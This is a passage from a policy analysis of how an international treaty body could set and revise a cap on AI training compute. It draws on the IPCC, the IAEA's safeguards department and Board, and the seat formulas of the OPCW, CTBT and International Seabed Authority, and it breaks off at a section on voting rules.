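| Possible cap | Chance that a permitted training run produces a listed capability within a year |
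|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 12% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 4% |
| 3 × 10²² FLOP | 1% |

Delegates could challenge these figures at the approval session. A government that thought the chance at 10²³ FLOP was 10% would have to say why, and the experts would answer. At the second session, the figures would be settled and delegates would decide how much risk to accept. A government could vote for a cap of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but it would have to admit that it was accepting a 12% chance. If there were only a single vote on the cap, it could avoid admitting this by claiming to doubt the evidence.

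The treaty could set the acceptable risk in advance. If it allowed no more than 5%, the experts' table would imply a cap of 10²³ FLOP and the delegates would have little left to decide. This would be quicker, but the approval session would then effectively decide the cap. Any government that wanted a higher cap would fight to lower the table's risk percentages, much as governments in Berlin fought over charts that might affect the Paris negotiations. It seems better to leave the acceptable risk to the second session, even though that gives delegates more room to choose badly.

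Separate sessions would reduce this pressure on the findings but not remove it, because delegates can work out which estimates would help them in the later vote. The rules for approval would therefore have to be stricter than the IPCC's. The experts should have an express veto over changes to any estimate, including deletions. Delegates could ask for clearer wording or a second way of presenting the data, which would meet Dubash and colleagues' objection. A government that still disagreed could attach a dissent but could not remove the estimate.

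Delegates voting on the cap should also rely on the experts' full report, not only on the approved summary. In 2014 the figures deleted from the summary remained in the full report, but few policymakers read it. If the treaty required delegates to consider every estimate in the full report before voting, a government would gain much less by cutting one from the summary.

The need for secrecy would make government approval harder than it is for climate science. The IPCC eventually publishes its drafts and review comments. A compute body would rely partly on company secrets, and publishing the details of a new training method could help others get around the cap. Two hundred delegations could hardly keep such a document confidential, but a council of 15 might if each member sent one or two cleared specialists. The body could then publish its estimates without the methods behind them.

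The IPCC has a faster procedure that could serve for routine updates. Its technical papers go through one review by experts and governments and then a final government review, each lasting at least four weeks. The authors finish the text in consultation with the Bureau, without a plenary session, and can put remaining disagreements in a footnote. Technical papers may draw only on existing IPCC reports, so a compute body would have to drop that restriction and let its experts use new data.

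Finally, the approval session would need a deadline. The IPCC's summary for policymakers cannot be published until governments approve it, which gives every objector leverage. A compute body could allow two days for a document of two or three pages. If delegates had not agreed by then, the experts' text would stand with any dissents attached, and the vote on the cap would go ahead on the date set in the treaty.

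## Staffing a permanent technical secretariat: the IAEA's safeguards department

The IPCC's authors are volunteers with other jobs, and they disperse once they finish their report. A body revising a compute cap would need permanent staff to produce new estimates every few months, based partly on data that companies keep secret. The closest existing model is the IAEA's safeguards department, whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons.

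Permanent staff can hold confidential data because they have a continuing duty of secrecy and work on systems that their employer controls. They can also measure algorithmic progress using the same definition and method each year. Since researchers define it in different ways, a consistent series might help delegates more than a cleverer one-off study. Staff can also respond at once, and the Director-General's thirty-day emergency power in the draft AI treaties would be of little use without people who could tell within days whether a new training method worked.

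### Hiring rules, staff numbers and money

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute makes "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the main test for hiring. Subject to that test, the agency must consider how much each member state contributes and recruit from as many regions as possible. Staff may not seek or accept instructions from outside the agency or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

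The Director-General serves a four-year term under the control of the Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states. A majority of the Board can give the staff orders, but no single government can.

Individual governments still find ways to gain access to the secretariat. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* reports that the Bush administration wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director-General, because it thought he was too lenient towards Iran. Governments can also gain access legally by paying for staff. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 16 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, have arrangements to fund junior professional officers, and they paid for 57 in the two years to June 2025. A compute body would do better to pool such money and choose the recruits itself.

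The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, according to Di Sario (2026) in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. In *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, Massimo Aparo, who has headed the safeguards department, put its staff at more than 900 people from 95 countries. About 350 are inspectors, according to heise online. The rest include analysts, laboratory staff and technicians.

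The IAEA has only partly succeeded in recruiting from every region. In June 2025, 108 of its 180 member states had nationals in its regular professional posts. Western Europeans held 33% of these posts, while people from the Far East held 8%, which was 52 fewer people than that region's share of the budget would imply. Austria, where the agency has its headquarters, had 62 professionals and China had 39. The location of a compute body's headquarters would probably affect who worked there in the same way.

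The agency normally limits professional staff to seven years, though it makes many exceptions. New inspectors take a basic course of roughly three months and then learn on the job, so experienced ones are hard to replace. In the two years to June 2025, 249 professionals left and 175 joined. Each professional vacancy drew an average of 142 applicants, but the agency had delayed hiring to save money. This left 199 of its 1,335 professional posts empty, 55 more than two years earlier.

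Member states set the agency's budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of an operational budget of €436.1 million. The secretariat had asked for 3.8% more each year to cover rising prices, but members agreed to no increase. The regular budget also does not cover about €40 million of the verification work planned for 2026, so the agency must look for donors. Many members also pay late. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that €124.2 million of the dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

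A government that disliked a compute cap could use the same methods to weaken the staff who measure its effects, leaving a sixth of their posts empty without having to challenge their estimates. A levy on large purchases of AI chips could help protect the secretariat by giving it an income that grows with the industry and does not depend on yearly votes.

### Refusing a named inspector

Iran's safeguards agreement, like those of other non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, lets it object to particular inspectors when the agency proposes them or at any time afterwards. The agency must then propose others. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director-General can take the matter to the Board.

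On 16 September 2023 Iran told the agency that it was withdrawing its acceptance of several inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) said they were experts with unique knowledge of enrichment technology and made up about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement "formally permitted" it. A diplomat quoted in Dawn (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

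Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, defended removing the inspectors by alleging that they had "politically oriented agendas", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. The following June, the Board urged Iran to take the inspectors back. Iran considered the request but refused, and Grossi concluded that "this ship has sailed", as Israel National News reported.

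States have some reason to want a right to refuse inspectors. American officials told *The New York Times* in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq, and a government might fear that a visitor to its data centres would pass secrets to a rival. But an unlimited right lets a state choose the least knowledgeable inspectors. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because so few people understand frontier training well enough to notice what is missing from a company's records that a state could do a lot of damage by rejecting ten of them.

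A compute treaty could let each government reject a fixed share of the inspectors the secretariat proposed, without giving reasons. A government would need evidence of misconduct to remove an inspector who had started work, and the inspector would stay until a replacement with similar skills arrived. The United States and China might each use all their rejections on the other's nationals. That would be workable if enough of the secretariat's specialists came from other countries.

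### Staff findings and Board votes

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director-General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides whether a state has broken its obligations and what to do about it. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting.

In the 2025 case against Iran, the IAEA's Board asked the Director-General for a full account of Iran's cooperation by spring 2025, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Member states received the report on 31 May. The agency had spent years investigating uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran had not explained the traces. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate "constitutes non-compliance", according to the resolution as quoted in the Kyabram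 Free Press. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

The Board has since voted on Iran three more times. The counts below come from UN Geneva (2025), Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025), Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

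| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Urges Iran to comply and to give information on its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Tells Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

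In the September 2026 vote, one member could not take part because it had not paid its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Russia and China voted against both the finding and the referral, and could have blocked either one under a consensus rule. They joined Iran in a statement that the referral risked politicising "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The decision to refer was indeed political, but the agency's staff did not make it. The staff reported what they could and could not verify, and governments then voted in a closed meeting on what to do about it.

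The staff could do this even when Iran gave them almost nothing. After the bombing, Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran by letter that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that no declared material had gone missing. A compute secretariat should be able to make the same kind of finding. If a company withheld its training records, the staff could report that they were unable to confirm its compliance with the cap, without having to prove a violation. The treaty could then require the company to stop large training runs until the staff could confirm compliance.

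Separating findings from votes does not fully protect the staff. Iran responded to the governments' vote in November 2025 by formally cancelling an agreement with the agency on how inspectors would return to the bombed sites. A state that lost a vote on a compute cap might similarly bar the people who measured training efficiency, and the next estimate would rest on worse data. The secretariat would need a second source of data, such as records from chip suppliers or companies in other countries.

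The procedure was also slow at the last stage. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board did so only after 15 months and a second resolution. A treaty with firm deadlines for each step would leave less room for such delays.

### A technical number that has stayed put

The agency's staff also use a number that resembles a compute cap in some ways. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. In the agency's safeguards glossary, it is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their visits so that they would probably notice the loss of one significant quantity before a state could turn it into a weapon.

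The number also affects how people understand a crisis. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that this would be enough for 10 weapons by the agency's measure, if Iran enriched it further. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and dividing that by 25 kg gives 10.6.

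Critics have long thought the figures too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government has since declassified that 4 kg can be enough. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that the Nagasaki design would still yield about a kiloton with 3 kg. They thought skilled designers could do the same with about 1 kg, and wanted the agency to cut its figures to roughly an eighth. By that standard, Iran's stock would have been enough for about 85 weapons.

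The agency replies in its glossary that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for an explosion, because it includes material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting and machining the metal. Defenders of the figure add that it applies to a state building its first bomb, which would probably be cautious. This answers part of the criticism but is less convincing for a technically advanced country, and the agency uses the same figure for all countries.

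The agency could change the 8 kg figure without a new treaty, because safeguards agreements under the NPT refer to "significant quantities" but do not define them. The Director-General appoints a panel of experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to advise on such questions. Many of its members work for national nuclear authorities. The figure has nevertheless stayed the same since the 1970s.

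Cost is probably a large part of the reason. A lower number would require more frequent inspections and more precise measurements, and members have just refused to cover inflation. It would also be hard to meet at some plants. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors use cameras, seals and other methods to make up for this. If the figure were cut to 1 kg, the same error would amount to eighty significant quantities.

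States with large nuclear industries would have to accept the extra inspections, and they have little reason to ask for them. The staff may also hesitate to adopt a standard they expect to miss.

A compute secretariat would face similar pressures and have less time to resist them. Its staff might come to favour a cap they could enforce with the inspectors they had, even after changes in training methods had made it too high. To prevent this, the treaty could require the staff to publish, on fixed dates, both the cap the evidence supported and the lowest cap they could verify. Delegates could then see the gap and decide whether to pay for more inspectors.

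A state breaks its obligations if it diverts any amount of plutonium, even less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. Like the lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the significant quantity does not define what is illegal, whereas a compute cap does.

### Pay, revolving doors and clearance

International salaries would not attract many frontier researchers. The IAEA's *Associate Ethics Officer(P1)*, an advertisement for a job at the lowest professional grade, lists a base salary from $43,834 plus a cost-of-living adjustment of $23,758. That makes about $67,600 tax-free, with help towards rent and school fees. Senior staff earn more, but even three times as much would be only about $200,000. Leading AI companies advertise several hundred thousand dollars a year for experienced researchers, often plus shares.

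The body could exempt some posts from the usual pay scale, as central banks and financial regulators often do. It could also avoid competing for the most expensive people, because measuring what a training run achieves takes different skills from inventing a better method. Academics, statisticians and evaluators at nonprofits already have many of the skills needed for measurement. The body would still need some people who had recently trained large models, because others might not know where efficiency gains could be hidden.

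A compute body would need to take more care over contract limits than the IAEA does. A seven-year limit brings in new knowledge and stops a few nationalities from holding posts for decades. But it would also send people who know every major developer's methods in detail back to the job market, where those developers would be the obvious employers. Staff who expected such a job might be lenient with a likely employer, and a company might hire them mainly for what they knew about its rivals.

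It would make sense to offer permanent contracts to staff who see confidential training records, and shorter ones to those who design tests or run the body's own experiments. Anyone who left the first group could receive part of their salary for two years in return for not joining an AI developer. Full-time staff usually could not afford to accept such a ban without pay, but experts who only sit on a panel could, since most keep their other jobs.

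Security clearance is a harder problem because governments normally grant it. If only people with a national clearance could see sensitive records, each government would control which of its nationals could do the work. It could withdraw a clearance much as Iran withdrew its acceptance of inspectors. The secretariat would need to vet staff itself, under the same rules for every nationality.

American companies and officials would probably not trust such vetting enough to let Chinese staff copy details of a new training method, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about American staff. The secretariat could reduce the risk by giving most staff only the totals they need, such as each model's training compute and test scores. A few could study the methods themselves in a secure room at the company and take away only their conclusions. Even so, the wiretapping of ElBaradei suggests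 that the body should expect its most powerful members to spy on it.

### Access to training records

Since October 2026, independent evaluators have worked inside two of the leading AI companies, which gives some idea of the access a secretariat could expect. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The company compared these staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

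OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (OpenAI, November 2026) states that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements are better than relying on whatever a company chooses to release. But both companies agreed to them voluntarily, and each keeps some control over what the public learns. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of its research had already shown that this control matters. That October, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk from misaligned models. It wrote that examples withheld from the public version made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The public version therefore lacked some of the most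 important evidence.

The comparison with bank examiners is also generous, because examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank cannot edit the report its regulator receives. A compute treaty should follow the bank model more closely. The secretariat would send its full findings to the delegates who vote on the cap, or to cleared specialists acting for them. Companies could propose redactions only to the published version, and the secretariat would decide whether to accept them. A company could appeal to an independent arbitrator, but the delegates would keep the full text during the appeal.

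The treaty would also need to list the records companies must keep. To estimate efficiency gains, staff would need the chip count, duration, model size, quantity of data and test results for each large run, including failed runs. They would also want the results of small experiments that compare a new method with an old one, because these isolate the gain from a single change. Companies run such experiments for their own purposes, so access to the results would save the secretariat much of the cost of repeating them.

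The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to people who work with the material. Agreements under the NPT are narrower and limit routine inspections to particular points in a facility. A compute secretariat might also have to accept limits on routine visits. The right to question employees privately would be worth keeping, because training records can be incomplete and the people who ran the experiments usually know when they are.

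### How many people it would take

A rough estimate of the staff can start from the companies whose records contain the best evidence. Belfield expects international oversight of frontier AI to concentrate on five to ten companies, each capable of one or two frontier training runs a year. The estimate below combines those workloads with these assumptions:

- Each company has six resident staff, as METR has at Anthropic.
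- Five people review each large run for 11 weeks, the time METR spent on its study of Anthropic's research. The team size is a guess.
- Staff work 44 weeks a year.
- The body has the same ratio of total staff to front-line staff as the IAEA's safeguards department, about 900 to 350.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5 | 10 |
| Large training runs a year | 5 | 20 |
| Resident staff | 30 | 60 |
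| Staff reviewing training runs | 6 | 25 |
| Total, including analysts and support | 93 | 219 |

The safeguards department costs about €190,000 a year per employee, so 219 people would cost about €42 million a year. If salaries made up 74% of that, as they do at the IAEA, tripling them would raise the total to about €103 million, still well below the IAEA's verification budget. MIRI estimates that a run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so twenty full-scale experiments of the body's own would add about $20 million.

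This staff could measure efficiency gains and advise on the cap, but could not enforce it. With a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ten organisations could afford to train near the limit. MIRI's draft would require approval and monitoring for every run above 10²² FLOP. If there were 500 such runs a year, and each needed two inspectors on site for five days, they would take 5,000 inspector-days. In 2023 the IAEA's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 40 days each. At that rate the body would need about 125 inspectors, or about 320 people including analysts and support staff. Adding the measuring staff would bring the total to between 400 and 550.

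The staffing estimate depends most on the assumed number of training runs. With 2,000 runs a year instead of 500, the inspection staff alone would be larger than the IAEA's entire safeguards department. Remote monitoring of chips could greatly reduce the number of visits, but only if the equipment worked reliably.

Recruitment could take longer than negotiators expect. The IAEA made 175 appointments to its regular professional posts in two years. At that pace, a new body would need two and a half years to hire 219 people, so its founders would have to start recruiting well before the treaty took effect.

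## Dividing the seats among states

The founders would have to choose which governments sit on the council, to which a secretariat of a few hundred people would report. The draft AI treaties propose either fifteen states or only the United States and China. Older organisations have divided their seats in other ways, and each formula would favour different countries if applied to AI.

### Where the compute and the chips are

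The United States, as the UN panel reported, has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI put China second with about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Epoch AI estimated that its list covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the shares are approximate. Chip-making is spread quite differently:

| | Compute | Role in making AI chips | AI developers |
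|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | Designs most of them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| China | About 15% | Makes its own, less advanced chips | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| Taiwan | Small | TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips | None at the frontier |
| European Union | Small | ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines TSMC needs | Mistral, in France |
| South Korea and Japan | Small | Korean firms make most of the fast memory; Japanese firms supply materials and equipment | Several, behind the frontier |
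| Gulf states | Small but growing | None | Technology Innovation Institute, in Abu Dhabi |

The Gulf states' rank depends on whether the treaty counts chips by location or by owner. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies as major users. Once finished, the campus would make the UAE one of the leading AI powers if chips are counted by location, but much of it could count as American if they are counted by owner. Location seems the better basis for a seat, because the host government has to let inspectors in.

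### Seats for the most advanced

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight world areas not represented among the ten. In practice this makes 13 designated members, who can return every year. All the agency's members elect the other 22 under regional quotas. These 22 serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. In September 2025 the agency's members elected 11, including Jordan, Niger and Peru (IAEA, 2025).

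Twelve governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, drafted the original formula in 1956. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how India warned that a Board dominated by industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" for the atomic age. Belgium, then a major supplier of uranium, wanted seats for producers of raw materials, arguing that there would be no agency without those producers. The first Statute therefore let Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal take turns in two seats. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could make the same argument today about chips.

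Applied to AI, this formula would certainly give seats to the United States and China. The other eight seats for the most advanced states would probably go to countries such as Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea and either India or the UAE. Their order would be debatable, since few notable AI models come from outside the United States and China. Brazil and South Africa would probably get seats as the leaders of their regions.

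Governments would also disagree about what "advanced" means. In 1988 an IAEA working group tested six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s another group largely agreed on the criteria but not on how to weigh them. A compute council would have to weigh data centres against chip factories and successful models, and each government would presumably prefer the measure on which it ranked highest.

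The formula has also been hard to change. In 1957, 23 of the agency's 60 members (38%) sat on the Board, compared with 35 of 180 (19%) now. In 1999 members approved an enlargement to 43 seats, but two thirds of them must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so. Mayhew finds that fewer than two states a year have accepted, so at that pace the change would take more than 25 more years even if the agency stopped growing.

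Adding a great power was much easier. When China joined in 1984, the Board recommended an extra designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion". A compute council could probably add a seat for a new AI power just as quickly, but smaller states could not count on winning more seats later and would have to get them in the founding treaty.

### Regional quotas with an industry test

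The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats. Each region chooses its own members, but Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves some places in each for the countries with the largest chemical industries:

| Region | Seats | Seats for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
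| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

For AI, this would spread seats far more widely than compute is spread. Africa would have three seats for its leading AI industries, although it has very few large clusters. Asia would have only four such seats, and China, Japan and South Korea would probably take three. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would have to compete for the last one or seek one of Asia's ordinary seats.

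The industry test depends on "internationally reported and published data". Chemical output is fairly easy to look up, but companies and governments often keep AI clusters secret. A compute treaty could count only clusters that a state had declared and let inspectors visit, which would give a country that wanted a seat a reason to disclose its chips.

An industry seat is also not guaranteed. The convention reserves these seats only "as a rule", and if a region cannot agree on its candidates, all members vote. Russia probably has the largest chemical industry in the Eastern European group, but in 2023 it lost its seat for the first time in the organisation's history (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*, 2023). In 2025 it lost again, to Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine (German Federal Foreign Office, *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the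 OPCW*). On 24 November 2026 it received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, its fourth defeat in a row, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

Russia's envoy complained that countries with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the council's seats, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported. The complaint is self-interested, but the fraction matters because substantive decisions need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28, so any 14 members can block one.

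Many governments thought Russia's defeats were deserved, and the OPCW has continued to work. A compute council that voted out the United States or China would be in much more trouble, because it would be setting a cap for the country that had the most to lose from the limit. Both countries would need permanent seats, or at least seats that didn't depend on an election.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, offers some improvements. Its planned council has 51 seats divided among six regions. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, each region must consider nuclear capability when filling at least a third of its seats, and may also consider states' monitoring stations, expertise and budget contributions. One seat in each region goes to the state that has waited longest, with ties broken alphabetically, so even a state that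 its neighbours dislike can expect a turn eventually.

The test-ban treaty also lists which states belong to each region. The IAEA has no such list, and 12 of its members cannot stand for election because they belong to no area group. Kazakhstan tried for about three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it in late 2025.

### Interest groups that can each block a decision

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a Council of 36 members. Under a 1994 agreement adopted by the UN General Assembly, four come from the largest consumers or importers of the metals concerned, four from the eight largest investors in seabed mining, and four from the major exporters. Six more represent developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked and island states, and 18 fill regional seats.

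Consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting "chamber", and the developing countries in the remaining seats form a fourth. If members can't reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore block a decision that the other 33 support.

An AI council might have these chambers:

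| Seabed chamber | Possible AI equivalent | Likely members |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Countries whose companies train the largest models | United States, China, France, Britain |
| Exporters | Countries essential to making chips | Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, and Taiwan if eligible |
| Consumers and importers | Large importers of AI chips | UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore |
| Developing countries | Developing countries without large AI industries | Brazil, Nigeria, Indonesia and others |

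This arrangement would give more influence to chip suppliers and the Gulf states than any other formula would. It might also be the most likely to deadlock. Three chip importers that had just paid for large data centres could stop a reduction that both the United States and China wanted. The United States and China together could not use their own chamber to block a decision unless Britain or France joined them. Even in a chamber by themselves, neither would have a veto, because one vote out of two is not a majority, so each would need a separate chamber to have one.

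A state that qualifies for more than one chamber can choose between them strategically. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) lists China among the possible consumers, investors, exporters and special-interest states, but China may represent only one of these groups. It sits with the consumers, which is a natural place for it because it accounts for 50.6% of world consumption of these metals by value, according to the Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026). In an AI council, China might prefer to join the chip-makers, where it could help block limits on its own factories. The rules should therefore assign each state to the chamber where its share is largest.

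Seabed negotiators also found ways to satisfy more states than there were seats. They promised the regions 37 places on a council of 36, so four of the five regions take turns giving one up. The region that does so may send a member without a vote. Individual states also share seats; Norway, for example, will take Italy's place for 2027, according to the International Seabed Authority's *The Council*.

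Italy has agreed to give up its seat if the United States joins. The 1994 agreement offers the United States a seat because it had the largest economy when the seabed rules took effect. The US government signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead. A guaranteed seat can make membership more attractive, but may not be enough to persuade a country to join.

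### A founding pair or a small club

The United States and Russia were the only members of the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The commission could change technical provisions without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. It needed no seat formula and could settle details privately. But neither member could outvote the other, so either could stop the commission's work by staying away. Russia called off a meeting planned for November 2022, and the commission did not meet again before the treaty expired in February 2026.

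ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, notes that many important decisions at ITER require unanimity. ITER shows that rival powers can share a technical project, but its members joined to gain technology, while members of a compute council would be giving some up.

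A similar AI club might include the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the UAE. It would cover nearly all known large clusters and most of the chip supply chain outside Taiwan, but most of Africa and Latin America would have no vote.

The formulas treat Taiwan, the EU and the Gulf states very differently:

| Formula | Taiwan | European Union | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
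| Most advanced | No seat under the usual rules | Several member states, but not the EU itself | Perhaps the UAE |
| Regional quotas | No seat under the usual rules | Many possible seats, in two regions | Competing with the rest of Asia |
| Interest groups | One of four supplier seats, if eligible | Seats in at least two chambers | A strong position among chip importers |
| Pair or small club | No seat unless the founders agree | None in a pair; one joint seat in a club | None in a pair; perhaps one in a club |

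Taiwan is the hardest case because China regards it as a province. The government in Taipei sat on the IAEA's Board in 1963 as "China", but the agency later expelled it. More recent bodies have admitted Taiwan under narrower labels. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and takes part in decisions on Pacific tuna as a "fishing entity" alongside China. A treaty could similarly define a "chip-making economy" and give it a seat without calling it a state. China might still refuse, because chips matter more to it than fishing rights. In that case Taiwan should at least have the right to see draft decisions and comment on them before a vote.

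The EU can join a treaty alongside its members. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Selected Decisions and Documents 30th Session* (2026), the Authority had 169 states and the EU as members in March 2025. Under the law of the sea convention, the EU's membership does not add to its states' votes. In a compute council, a single EU seat would leave more room for other regions. France might object, since it could probably win its own seat, but member countries with little AI industry would have more influence through the EU than alone.

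### Small or wide

A small council can act faster. When IAEA members discussed a Board of 44 in the 1980s, the United States warned that enlargement would make consultation, consensus and scheduling harder. Supporters of enlargement, led by Italy and Spain, replied that a larger Board would be more transparent and give more countries a sense of responsibility. Both sides were probably right, but an AI council would have less time to spare than the IAEA did.

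A small council also matches how power is distributed, since the United States and China together have about 90% of the compute in the largest known clusters. Adding more members would achieve little if either country refused to comply.

But a country's share of world compute mainly indicates how much it would lose under a cap. A country with a small share could still break the cap. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a thousand H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so almost any government or large company could afford to break a cap that low. Each time the council lowered the cap, it would need the cooperation of more countries.

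AI chips also cross borders despite American export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If a compute cap applied only to the members of a small club, developers could move their chips to a country outside it. If it applied to every country, governments with no vote would have to search their own warehouses for chips on behalf of those that had one, and some would do so reluctantly or not at all.

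### What makes a decision seem legitimate

Research on public opinion suggests that fair procedures and good results both make an international organisation seem more legitimate. In a survey experiment in four countries, reported in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) varied how they described international organisations and measured how legitimate people considered them. Both procedures and performance mattered, and people valued democracy, expertise and fairness in organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate.

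Leaders seem to have similar views. In *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2021), Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg surveyed 860 people in leading positions in politics, business, the media and other fields in six countries, including the United States and Russia but not China. Those who were more satisfied with an organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness also considered it more legitimate. This correlation may exist partly because people who already approved of an organisation rated everything about it highly.

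Forethought also summarises a survey of people who work at international organisations. Respondents tended to see organisations as more legitimate when membership was regional instead of global, when outside groups had access, and when members debated issues seriously. They thought organisations were worse at solving problems when they decided by consensus. People inside an organisation are not the best judges of how it looks to countries it leaves out, so these results are only weak support for a small council.

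None of these studies measured whether governments obeyed decisions they disliked. A government that defies a compute cap risks sanctions, a risk people don't face when they call a procedure unfair in a survey. The studies give some support for publishing reasons and hearing outsiders, but they cannot show how many seats would secure compliance.

A council of about 15 seems a reasonable compromise. The United States and China could have permanent seats, and four more could go to countries with large amounts of declared compute or an essential role in making chips. The council would use published data to recalculate which countries qualify for those four every two years. The other nine could be regional seats, with at least one in each region going to the state that had waited longest. Most countries would still have no vote at any given time, but each would have a realistic prospect of getting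 one.

The treaty should put the seat formula in an annex that members can revise by a large majority, so that changes do not stall as the enlargement of the IAEA's Board has. States without a seat could attend, speak and see the evidence. This would be easy to grant but would not fully satisfy them. When the IAEA invited Ghana and Tunisia to sit with its Board without votes in 1962, critics called it "second-class membership".

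## How each voting rule works on a proposal to lower a cap

The founders must decide how many votes it takes to change the cap, however they divide the seats. Seven governments whose opinions stay the same can cut a cap to a fifth of its level under one voting rule but leave it unchanged under another.

### Ways of counting

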